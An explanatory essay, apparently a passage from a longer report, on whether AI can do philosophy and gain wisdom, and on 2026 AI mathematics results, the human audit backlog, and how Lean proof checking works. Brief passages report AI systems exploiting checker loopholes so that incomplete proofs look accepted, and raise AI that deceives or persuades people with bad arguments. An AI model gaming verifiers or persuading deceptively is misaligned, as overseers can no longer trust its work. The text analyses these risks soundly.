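Part of the case rests on how people became able to do philosophy. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, a player may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. Solving this puzzle did not help anyone's ancestors have more children. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and philosophical ability came along with general intelligence. Bentham's Bulldog infers that developers who deliberately aim at clear thinking should do at least as well as evolution did, and that philosophical skill might even come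 by default with superintelligence.

This assumes that people have philosophical knowledge. The most convincing examples in the post are things that nobody can verify but almost everybody accepts, such as that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago with the appearance of age. The author also claims to know the right answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability on which experts are split. If the experts on one side are wrong despite years of careful thought, general intelligence doesn't guarantee the right answer.

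AI might also lack relevant experiences that people have. For example, a system that cannot feel pain might not see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AI systems pick up many human intuitions from human writing, so current models already agree that intense, pointless pain is bad. If that isn't enough, developers could try to build conscious AI to do the moral thinking. But learning from human writing helps most with judgments that people have already made, and the hope was that AI would go beyond those.

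The post also raises a deeper worry about starting points. Reasoning can make someone's beliefs consistent, but a person who starts from false assumptions can be consistent and still wrong. More intelligence might produce an ideal Kantian, who puts duties first, and an ideal utilitarian, who puts total well-being first, who are equally good philosophers. Bentham's Bulldog thinks enough competence would probably reveal which moral theories are true, much as enough competence in biology reveals that evolution is true. But biologists had fossils and, later, DNA to settle their disagreements.

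The author's impression is that present systems answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students or professional philosophers.

### Why philosophy might lag behind science

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and AI safety, thinks it is risky to count on any of this. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. It is painfully slow, but it may work on any kind of problem. Its greatest successes have been finding faster methods for particular kinds of question. Philosophers once tackled scientific problems one by one, then worked out how science in general should proceed. They have not done this for philosophy itself. Metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, is much less developed than the philosophy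 of science.

Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may go on revising its answer indefinitely. Even if it will eventually settle on the right answer, an onlooker who has seen the same answer for a hundred years can't be sure it is final, because a new argument may still turn up, whereas in mathematics a proof can settle the question.

He also divides philosophical reasoning into parts to show why it would be hard to learn from examples. People propose ideas and arguments, evaluate them, and gradually change how they do both in response to past arguments. A machine-learning system could perhaps learn to evaluate arguments as people do, and a search program could then look for arguments that the system rated highly. But there are few good examples of people proposing new ideas, and the gradual change happens inside people's heads, so no training data can capture it. Without that change,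 the system would keep applying the standards of its training data. A system trained on the moral judgments of 1700 might have rated poorly the arguments that later turned people against slavery.

*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (Dai, 2024) compares AI's difficulty with philosophy to image generators' difficulty with hands. At the time, image generators produced impressive landscapes but also people with six fingers. Dai expected developers to fix this eventually, since anybody can recognise a bad hand and it is easy to take more photographs of good ones. Philosophy also has a shortage of good training data, but more good philosophy is slow to produce, and people can't easily tell how well an AI system is doing. Dai noted in a later comment that image generators had become much better at hands. This fits his argument, so it isn't evidence that AI will improve at philosophy in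 the same way.

He thinks a lag would be dangerous because technology would force decisions on people before they had the wisdom to make them. For instance, if it became possible to fix a society's values permanently, many people might lock in their present religion or ideology to show their loyalty. AI systems might also become very good at persuading people with bad philosophical arguments. Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending against this may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take several decades or more.

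In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2023) reports that he looked for others working on the problem and found almost nobody. One person he spoke to was fairly sure of having a solution but was too busy to publish it. The problem has since attracted a little more attention. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) discusses the widespread sense that making AI safe is partly a philosophical problem. In June 2026, Forethought interviewed Dai about whether the wisdom of the leading AI systems will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

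### Is philosophy so different?

The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a non-natural science, like mathematics, and thinks it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that if philosophers use methods much like those of scientists, AI systems that can do science should be able to do philosophy. If philosophy advances through thousands of small contributions, as Williamson also holds, many copies of a system could work on different parts at once. The post nevertheless considers Dai more likely to be right.

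One objection in the replies to the post is that people have formal accounts of ideal reasoning in mathematics and science, but not in philosophy. Mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for prediction that uses every hypothesis a computer could express and gives more weight to simpler ones. If philosophy is just another science, it is odd that people understand its methods so much less well.

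This is a real difference, but AI doesn't always need a theory of what it is learning. Language models learned to write clear prose although nobody has a formal theory of it. They had plenty of examples, and readers mostly agree about which are good. Philosophers agree less, and their arguments are much harder to check. To be certain that a chess move is best, a player has to consider the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. Finding out whether a philosophical argument survives every objection may be much the same, except that nobody can list all the objections and replies that are allowed.

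A commenter on Dai's post about hands asked why AI systems shouldn't become competent at philosophy by learning from the existing literature and human feedback. The commenter also argued that people would notice if an AI system were bad at philosophy and would not hand power to it, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. But bad philosophy is harder to notice than bad mathematics, because a bad philosopher may be fluent, well read and very persuasive without making claims that somebody can refute. The commenter accepted that philosophy might be hard to evaluate, but saw this as one case of a wider problem that also affects economic policy. Dai replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. He was uncertain about many of the other points, and thought the uncertainty itself left a lot of room for risk.

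Another critic, replying to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, rejects the idea that philosophy can do without experiments. The critic argues that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and expects to learn more about philosophy from building a company than from thinking hard in isolation. When Dai asked for examples of philosophical questions that anyone had cleared up this way, the critic wrote mostly about practical skills and personal values, which hardly helps with Newcomb's problem. The argument is more plausible for political philosophy, because an AI system could draft a thousand constitutions in an hour, but people would need years to find out what it is like to live under one. This means *s* is not close to zero where that kind of experience matters.

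AI will probably be better at some kinds of philosophy than others. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* argues that advanced AI will probably be relatively bad at most philosophy, because philosophy is hard to train for, but that it could make progress by writing proofs. For example, a proof might show that no moral theory can satisfy all of five attractive principles. Philosophers would still have to decide which principle to give up. The post also warns that training AI specifically for philosophy could make it better at persuading people of false positions.

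How far AI could speed up philosophy also depends on what philosophy is for. Wittgenstein thought its job was to clarify language rather than to build theories. If he was right, AI may already be close to the best human philosophers, since language models are good at criticising and clarifying text, and companies have a strong incentive to make them better at it. That skill is less reassuring for someone who wants philosophy to answer questions such as what people owe to future generations.

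### Testing philosophical ability

One way to test AI on philosophy is to separate questions with a single answer that no expert would dispute from questions on which experts disagree. Oesterheld and colleagues did this for decision theory in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024). The models that did better on the undisputed questions also tended to favour evidential decision theory, which recommends taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

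We would expect this pattern if better reasoners were converging on the truth. But the more capable models may also have been trained on similar texts and in similar ways, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. The undisputed questions test whether a model can apply theories correctly, and a philosopher can do that very well while holding the wrong theory.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to practical judgment. They asked Americans to rate moral advice from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. On average, participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But developers train chatbots partly on human approval, so a chatbot could impress readers without having especially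 good judgment.

Neither study tested whether AI can produce new philosophy that lasts. That test would be slow, because philosophers often take decades to decide which ideas were important.

### Wisdom as stored experience

A system could become very good at argument without becoming wise. Rudolf Laine's essays on this subject won first prize in a competition with 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Laine starts by distinguishing two ways of solving problems. Direct optimisation means searching through the alternatives on the spot, while amortised optimisation means applying the results of earlier work. A chess player optimises directly when calculating a move in an unfamiliar position, and relies on amortised optimisation when playing a memorised opening that generations of players have tested.

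Laine argues that a lot of wisdom is amortised. People get it from written knowledge and from cultural evolution, in which practices that work tend to survive. Someone who makes arrows the traditional way benefits from centuries of trial and error, even without knowing what each step is for.

Stored lessons like these are most useful when the world changes slowly. If AI fitted a century of change into a decade, circumstances that would once have lasted thirty years would last three, and many lessons would be out of date before anyone finished learning them. Laine expects this kind of wisdom to become relatively less important as AI speeds up change, although his model suggests it is unlikely to become irrelevant.

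AI could weaken human cultural evolution but be very good at its own version of it, because AI systems are so easy to copy, while a human apprentice may need years to absorb what a master knows. AI could also help people distil lessons from books, or simulate situations that nobody has faced. Laine thinks these methods could prevent some large strategic mistakes. He is more doubtful that they could prevent mistakes that come from thinking about a problem in entirely the wrong terms, since a simulation built on those terms would repeat the mistakes.

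David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan and one of the judges, wasn't convinced that stored experience makes people wise. In comments AI Impacts published with the results, he argued that people inherit superstitions as well as good arrows, and that some ideas spread only because they are good at spreading. On Manley's view, a wise person knows why a tradition deserves trust in the case at hand, and sometimes rejects it. He also worried about people trusting AI systems for their deep insights when nobody can follow the reasoning. If Manley is right, AI could build up practical lessons very quickly, but people who followed them blindly would be no wiser.

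Thane Ruthenis, who won second prize, set out to define both philosophy and wisdom clearly enough for people to automate them. *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* defines philosophy as the process of deriving new ontologies, which here means ways of dividing reality into areas that people can study separately. The formal version relies on probabilistic independence. Roughly, if *H* is a general description and *L₁* and *L₂* are two of the things it covers, a good division makes

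P(L₁ | L₂, H) = P(L₁ | H)

In words, once somebody knows *H*, they can learn nothing more about *L₁* from *L₂*. A botanist who knows the general facts about oaks learns very little about an oak in Wales by examining one in Poland, so "oak" is a useful category.

Manley pointed out that theoretical physicists also look for new ontologies, for example when they ask whether strings are the basic constituents of matter. Another judge, the philosopher Bradford Saad, thought the definition captured at best a narrow part of philosophy. The definition fits the search for better concepts, and under it AI systems that discover new scientific concepts would already be philosophers. It doesn't obviously cover the question of who should get a scarce drug, because people may share all the relevant concepts and still disagree.

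Ruthenis's account of wisdom is more useful here. Ruthenis describes wisdom as rules of thumb for predicting what will happen in the real world if one relies on one's other rules of thumb. Suppose a manager calculates that one lie would save a project. A wise manager has learned that such calculations tend to leave out the chance of discovery and the loss of trust, and so distrusts the result even without finding the mistake. Manley liked this account because it explains why some inherited habits are not wise, and why people can sometimes reach a wise conclusion by careful thought alone. Ruthenis thinks AI systems would be capable of both philosophy and wisdom.

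Chris Leong, another prizewinner, suggests that there could be a "wisdom explosion", by analogy with Good's intelligence explosion. One way he considers to make AI wise is to train it to imitate people a company regards as wise. This would avoid having to define wisdom, but the result would depend on whom the company chose.

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson and colleagues (2024) treat wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis cannot solve. Some are simple rules of thumb. Others involve metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other perspectives and adapting to the context. Johnson and colleagues argue that current AI systems are particularly poor at metacognition, and that improving it would make them safer and more reliable in unfamiliar situations.

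Developers can measure part of this. If a system gives 100 answers and is 90% confident in each, about 90 should be right, and if only 70 are, developers can correct the system. They can do this for weather forecasts, medical diagnoses and anything else where the right answer eventually becomes known. They can't do it when a system is 90% confident that the youngest patients should get a drug first, because no later result will show whether that judgment was right.

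## Mathematics in 2026: results faster than people could read them

Mathematicians can check AI's answers more reliably than people in most other fields can, and they have long practice reading one another's proofs. If people could keep up with AI anywhere, it should be in mathematics. In May 2026 mathematicians had one important AI result to read, in August ten more, and in October several hundred in a single day. An explanation of the first result appeared the day it was announced, but explanations of the others came much more slowly.

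### One result in May

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane. A suitably scaled square grid gives somewhat more than *n* pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, with the maximum being n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. For some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances.

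The proof treats points as complex numbers, so two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. It uses larger and larger number systems, each containing a set *U* of numbers with absolute value 1. If *p* is a point well inside the arrangement and *u* belongs to *U*, then *p* + *u* is also in the arrangement, one unit from *p*. Each such *p* therefore has as many points one unit away as *U* has members. As the number systems get larger, *U* grows fast enough relative to the arrangement to produce the extra ε.

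On the same day, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, which contains a shorter, human-checked version of the proof and their individual reflections. The paper has nine authors, but Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, name only the first five.

The nine found the model's argument more complicated than necessary. It relied on many prime numbers, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, noticed that a single prime would do. They also traced the crucial ideas to earlier work in number theory and worked out an explicit exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. That is enough to disprove the conjecture, though the difference is too small to notice with any number of points a person could draw.

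People improved substantially on the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Other researchers built on it, and one group showed that a well-known conjecture about sums and products fails for real numbers. By June, people understood the disproof, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) had a formal proof in 14,831 lines of Lean that assumed only two older theorems.

### Ten results in August

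On 1 August, OpenAI published results on ten more problems, including the packing of high-dimensional spheres and a lattice problem related to cryptography. Each came with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. That figure leaves out the failures, and OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company also tried other major problems without success, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

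One of the ten results concerned quantum parallel repetition, which the computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes a "complicated mix of feelings" and writes that this batch affected him in a way the earlier AI results had not.

No group of named experts published a digested version of all ten. OpenAI's records listed the Lean proofs as "agent-reviewed", meaning reviewed by AI. Four weeks later, according to Kallel and El Louadi, mathematicians still had not settled whether the formal proof about Connes's rigidity conjecture matched the claim as stated in words.

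### Several hundred in a day

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, or "families", after trying about 4,000. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed to have solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%.

The proofs took surprisingly little computation and money to find, given that the problems had occupied mathematicians for decades. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this costs between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI made about eleven attempts for every success, so if the failures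 cost as much as the successes, the full cost was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

By 10 October, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives a share of 22% at release, or 162 of the 722 manuscripts. The figures are compatible, because 42% of the 372 problems is about 156, and many problems had more than one manuscript. OpenAI promised to add formal proofs as it obtained them, so the share has probably risen since. In *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow, who compiled a guide to the parts closest to computer science, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

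Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error, such as a plus where there should be a minus, led to the withdrawal of three manuscripts. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues count another 14 proofs that needed repairs within days, which they consider normal for research at this level. The withdrawals and repairs affected about 2% of the manuscripts, but that figure includes only errors that had already been found.

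Other results in the release depend on one another in the same way. One manuscript proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof uses two other results from the release. If each of the three arguments had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 0.95³, or about 86%. With ten such arguments, it would be about 60%. Mathematicians have always built on one another's papers, but they have usually had time to find mistakes in the earlier ones first.

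### Trying to read the proofs

The October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast algorithm can do it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes the messages she sent him on the evening of the release.

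Moshkovitz wrote that the paper felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics." It cited earlier results without explaining why they applied, despite known reasons to think they couldn't, and many of the citations were irrelevant. The proof rests on a new way of encoding information and a test for errors in it, which she called "alien craziness." She could not find a clear statement of what the test accepts and rejects, so she asked OpenAI's model Astra, which produced one by combining claims from all over the paper. She concluded that nobody could read the paper without AI help, though she also thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from it.

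This was one expert's first evening with one paper, which might look easier after a month. But Aaronson wrote the next day that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. The Unique Games proof had a Lean certificate verifying it, but even a leading specialist could not yet explain it.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes similar obstacles. Some manuscripts run to 170 to 200 pages, and finding the main idea can mean tracing dependencies across many sections. Xie used AI to prepare a guide to 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems were prominent. Each entry lists the claim, the new methods, the older results behind them and the steps that need a closer look. The guide can help a specialist decide where to start, but Xie did not check the proofs as a whole or run any of the Lean files.

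Mathematicians disagreed about whether to welcome the release. *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (Häggström, 2026) lists five results on percolation, the study of how connections spread through random networks. Häggström had worked hard on these problems in the 1990s and early 2000s without solving them. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI and complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied that mathematical problems are open to anyone who wants to try them, but he still wanted human understanding to stay central, partly because people who understood the new ideas could use them elsewhere.

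### The Riemann hypothesis, and what people had digested

The October release also included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating the number of primes up to *x*. The October result limits the formula's error to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly √x. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes up to 10²⁴. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the October limit allows an error of about 10²¹, or about 5% of the total, while the full hypothesis would allow only about 10¹².

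Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November that he had proved the full hypothesis with the company's model Claude. According to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, he published a Lean proof and a short explanatory note, but no conventional paper. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even without an outside force. They had not released its numerical part when Liu wrote.

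The Riemann proof is more than a thousand times as long as the June version of the unit-distance proof:

| Proof | Lines of Lean | Time needed at one second a line |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | 14,831 | 4 hours |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | about 230,000 | 64 hours |
| Navier–Stokes without one | about 600,000 | 167 hours |
| Riemann hypothesis | about 17.4 million | 4,830 hours |

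The last figure is about two and a half years of full-time work. Nobody has to do that work to find out whether the proof is valid, because a program checks the lines. Length is also a crude guide to difficulty, since another formal version of the unit-distance proof took about 33,000 lines. But anyone who wants to know *why* the hypothesis holds has to find the ideas in those 17.4 million lines, with only a short note to help.

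In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that to take years and asks how many more such results will arrive while mathematicians are still working on this one. He also notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction by then, while several without one had.

People had meanwhile made good progress on a few of the year's other results. The Komlós conjecture says that, given any number of vectors of length at most 1, one can put a plus or minus sign on each so that every coordinate of their sum stays below a fixed constant. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes what happened after Guo, Fang and Lu published the first proof, which was very technical and gave a constant of about 7.5. Akbas and Sra reduced the constant to about 6.9 with AI assistance. Much of the machinery turned out to matter only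 for getting a small constant, and Bandeira published a simpler version without it. Karingula and Lovett then found an elementary proof, and Bansal explained another approach.

Something similar happened with the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard logic problem always takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI posted a refutation in October, and Mazor and Pass followed in November with one they call elementary. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites both.

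Some results are easier to understand because of their form. In July, Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture with a counterexample, an explicit formula that violates it. Other people verified the formula with a proof checker within a day, and the mathematician Terence Tao published an explanation. Only 78 of the 372 October results were counterexamples. Most of the others were general proofs, which require readers to follow an argument that covers every case.

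### Claims arrive faster than experts can judge them

Kallel and El Louadi explain the backlog by comparing two rates. Let *g* be the cost of generating one claim with a computer-checked proof, *H* the number of hours that experts in a subfield can spend on checking each month, and *a* the hours needed for one audit. An audit here means judging whether the formal statement says the same thing as the claim in words. Then:

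claims arriving each month = budget ÷ g

claims judged each month = H ÷ a

Suppose a company spends $500,000 a month producing claims at $1,000 each, which gives 500 claims. If experts have 200 hours a month and each audit takes 20, they can judge 10 claims, leaving 490 unjudged. After a year, the backlog is 5,880 claims. If the cost per claim then halves, the company produces 1,000 a month and the experts still judge 10. To keep up with even the original 500, the experts would need 10,000 hours a month or would have to finish each audit in 24 minutes.

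The rates of writing and reading proofs used to be linked, because the same people did both. Someone who read a proof line by line would probably also notice if the statement at the top was wrong. A program that checks the lines does not detect this, so an expert has to check the statement separately. This work is less rewarding than reading the proof, because the expert does not learn a new technique from it.

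Kallel and El Louadi support the argument with measurements of the August release. The Lean proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, about 379 times as much as the statements that people needed to read, which took up 55.6 kilobytes. The statement about Connes's conjecture was 223 lines long. But the statements contained 218 definitions that OpenAI's system had written in place of the ones in Lean's shared library. An expert would have to compare each with its usual meaning, so the audits remained hard even though the statements were short.

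The comparison between May and August is suggestive, but as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge, it involves only two releases by one company. A famous conjecture that anyone can picture will also attract volunteers more easily than ten technical results in different fields. The October release fits their argument too. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems, though only four days had passed.

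Finding enough hours may be less of a problem than the example suggests. Auditing all 372 October results at 20 hours each would take 7,440 hours, which 93 people could do in two weeks of full-time work. The profession has that much time, but it is harder to find people who know the right subfield, read Lean fluently and will do the job, usually without pay. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results, which could make people more willing to do it.

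### Could an audit take less time?

Audit times vary widely. The formal statement of October's partial Riemann result is nine lines long and uses the shared library's definition of the function involved. A number theorist who reads Lean might audit it in an hour. If every claim took an hour, 200 hours would cover 200 of the 500 monthly claims, and the backlog would grow by 300 a month instead of 490. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever possible, so they accept that better engineering can reduce *a* somewhat, though they doubt that *a* can ever approach zero.

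Understanding the same result means working through a 199-page paper, which better exposition can speed up but a short formal statement can't. If one group spends 500 hours simplifying a proof, and 100 later readers then need 10 hours each to understand it instead of 100, the group has saved them 9,000 hours. But someone still has to do the first 500 hours of work, and in May that took experts of the kind in shortest supply. OpenAI has said it will improve the writing and citations in future releases, which would reduce the work most for these first readers.

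AI can also help people read this work. Astra gave Moshkovitz a statement that she couldn't find in the paper. Xie's AI-assisted survey picked out a lemma from a manuscript on circuits, the networks of simple logical operations that theorists use to model computation. The manuscript used the lemma to prove that three-layer circuits for a certain problem must be large. Xie reports extending the result to every fixed depth from three upwards, so a reader could get a new result from the release without first understanding all of it.

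This reduces *a* only if the help is reliable. If an AI system gives a fluent explanation of a bad argument, a reader may finish sooner but reach the wrong conclusion. During the Connes dispute, some people decided which side was right by asking language models. Kallel and El Louadi object that this replaces expert judgment with the output of systems much like the one that produced the claim.

Experts can also start with the results that many others rely on, where an error does far more damage. The rate argument gives every claim equal weight. If 50 of the 500 monthly claims supported most of the rest, auditing those 50 at 20 hours each would take 1,000 hours, five times the 200 hours the experts have. If better statements and AI help also cut each audit to four hours, the experts would have enough time for all 50. For the other 450 claims, people would have to rely on the Lean check and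 on the developer's assurance that the formal statement was the right one.

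## Computer-checked proofs and what people must still check

Lean can confirm that a proof of several million lines contains no invalid step, but not that the theorem it proves is the one people wanted proved.

### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof begins with a statement, which can itself be wrong. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that version is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, but won't accept any proof of it.

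The meaning of a formal statement depends on its definitions, such as the one that makes 0 a natural number. Many definitions come from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts have reviewed them. When Mathlib lacks a concept, whoever writes the statement has to define it locally, and perhaps nobody else has read that definition.

Lean stores a proof as a proof term, an expression that records every step. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel, a small program inside Lean, checks that every part of the term fits the statement. People and AI systems can build the term however they like, because the kernel checks only the finished term.

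Proofs also rest on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Most Lean proofs use only three standard ones, including one that lets mathematicians pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. But a project can add its own axioms. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line by citing it. People can catch this with a Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

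The same list shows unfinished steps, which authors mark with the word "sorry". *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) illustrates this with the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, where *a* and *b* are not negative. The inequality holds because (√a − √b)², which expands to a − 2√(ab) + b, can't be negative. An author can write the main proof first and put "sorry" where the proof about the square should go. The main argument then has no gap of its own, but it depends on an unproved step. When the author fills in that step, the list shrinks to the three standard axioms.

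The kernel can itself have bugs. In 2026, Lean's developers had to deal with one that made the kernel unsound, meaning that it could have accepted a proof of something false. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an older bug outside the kernel that made at least three proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 look complete when they weren't. It warns that AI systems trained to get proofs accepted will find and exploit any such loophole. A second checker, Comparator, helps by taking the statement from a separate file, testing whether the proof establishes exactly that statement, and allowing only approved axioms. For its August release, OpenAI also set Comparator up to use a second, independent kernel, so a bad proof would have to get past both.

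None of these checks relies on the honesty or skill of whoever wrote the proof. If a careless or deceptive AI system submits a proof with an invalid step, the kernel will reject it, just as multiplication exposes a wrong factorisation. No mathematician can personally check every result they use, so they have tended to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) argues that they can build on a formalised result wherever it first appeared.

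But someone has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the 13 million lines in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. The machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof uses only the three standard axioms and contains no "sorry".

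Mickus and Petkevičius point out that an odd or trivial lemma can't make a correct main statement false once the kernel has accepted the whole proof. AI-written proofs contain plenty of clutter. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured 96 projects from OpenAI's library and found that 40% of the proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Mathlib. This clutter doesn't affect a proof's validity, but it matters to anyone who wants to learn from the proof.

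### Who decides what a statement means?

Kallel and El Louadi, whose comparison of the May and August releases first raised the backlog problem, separate three questions that people run together when they say that a proof "has been verified":

- Does the proof follow? The kernel answers this, at a cost that is falling towards zero.
- Does the formal statement mean the intended question? Someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean has to judge, and the work per claim stays about the same.
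- Does the result matter? Referees and other mathematicians work this out over time, and it gets harder as claims multiply.

Some people argue that no program can ever check whether a formal statement matches what it is meant to describe. The argument goes back to a dispute over whether people could prove computer programs correct. In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that people trust theorems because other people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use them, and that nobody would do this for long, unreadable computer proofs. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a narrower point. He argued that a formal proof can show how formal objects relate to one another, but not that any of them matches something outside the formal system, such as a physical machine.

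Kallel and El Louadi apply this to mathematics. Suppose someone wants a program to confirm that a formal statement *S* means the same as an informal question *Q*. The program can compare only formal objects, so someone first has to write *Q* formally, as *S′*. The program may then prove that *S* and *S′* are equivalent, but it can't show that *S′* means the same as *Q*. Writing another formal version would leave the same problem, so somebody eventually has to judge, without a proof, that some formal statement means what the mathematicians meant.

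This seems right as an argument about proof, but it doesn't follow that a person has to make the judgment, or that people make it well. A language model can read a paper in English and compare it with the Lean code without first writing an *S′*. Neither the model's judgment nor an expert's is a proof, so whether to rely on the model depends on how often each is wrong.

The best evidence on this comes from Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Over ten months, the team wrote Lean statements, without proofs, of the main theorems of 50 papers from a top mathematics journal. Mathematicians experienced in Lean reviewed every statement in depth. The team then ran three AI audits, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol. They told the systems to look for subtle errors, try special cases and, where possible,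 disprove the formal statement.

The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements, all of which had passed human review. In seven other cases, the formal statement matched the paper, but the published theorem was false as written because its authors had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. One of these theorems puts an upper limit on a positive quantity, but the limit includes the logarithm of a number ℓ and falls to zero when ℓ is 1. The authors had meant ℓ to be at least 2.

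The team reviewed the AI findings by hand and has found no more mistakes since publishing the dataset. So AI caught errors that careful experts had missed, which is a reason not to leave all the checking to people. Nobody knows how many errors both the experts and the AI missed. By early October, other groups had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. These proofs rule out mistakes that would make those 40 statements false, but they don't rule out mistakes that make a statement too weak, since a weak statement can still be true and provable.

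AI audits also miss errors, as *Paper2Lean* (2026) shows with a remark from a paper on optimisation. According to the original remark, a system settles down in a strong sense if the space has a certain property. The AI-written Lean statement assumed the property and concluded the same property. Its proof was a function that returns its input, which proves any claim of the form "if A, then A". The AI system checked the statement's meaning and passed it, and the kernel correctly accepted the proof.

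Hiding the source at first can make such checks stricter. In *AIProver* (2026), an AI judge must write in plain English what the Lean code asserts before comparing that description with the source. A judge that had just written "if this property holds, then this property holds" would probably notice that the statement assumes its own conclusion.

Programs can also prove that some formal statements are wrong. If a program finds a counterexample to the formal version of a theorem that mathematicians know to be true, the formal version must be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched five collections of Lean problems for such counterexamples and for assumptions that contradict one another, and found 398 defects with machine-checked evidence. This method cannot show that a formal version is right, and it misses versions that are true but easier than the original.

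### One constant for all packings, or one for each

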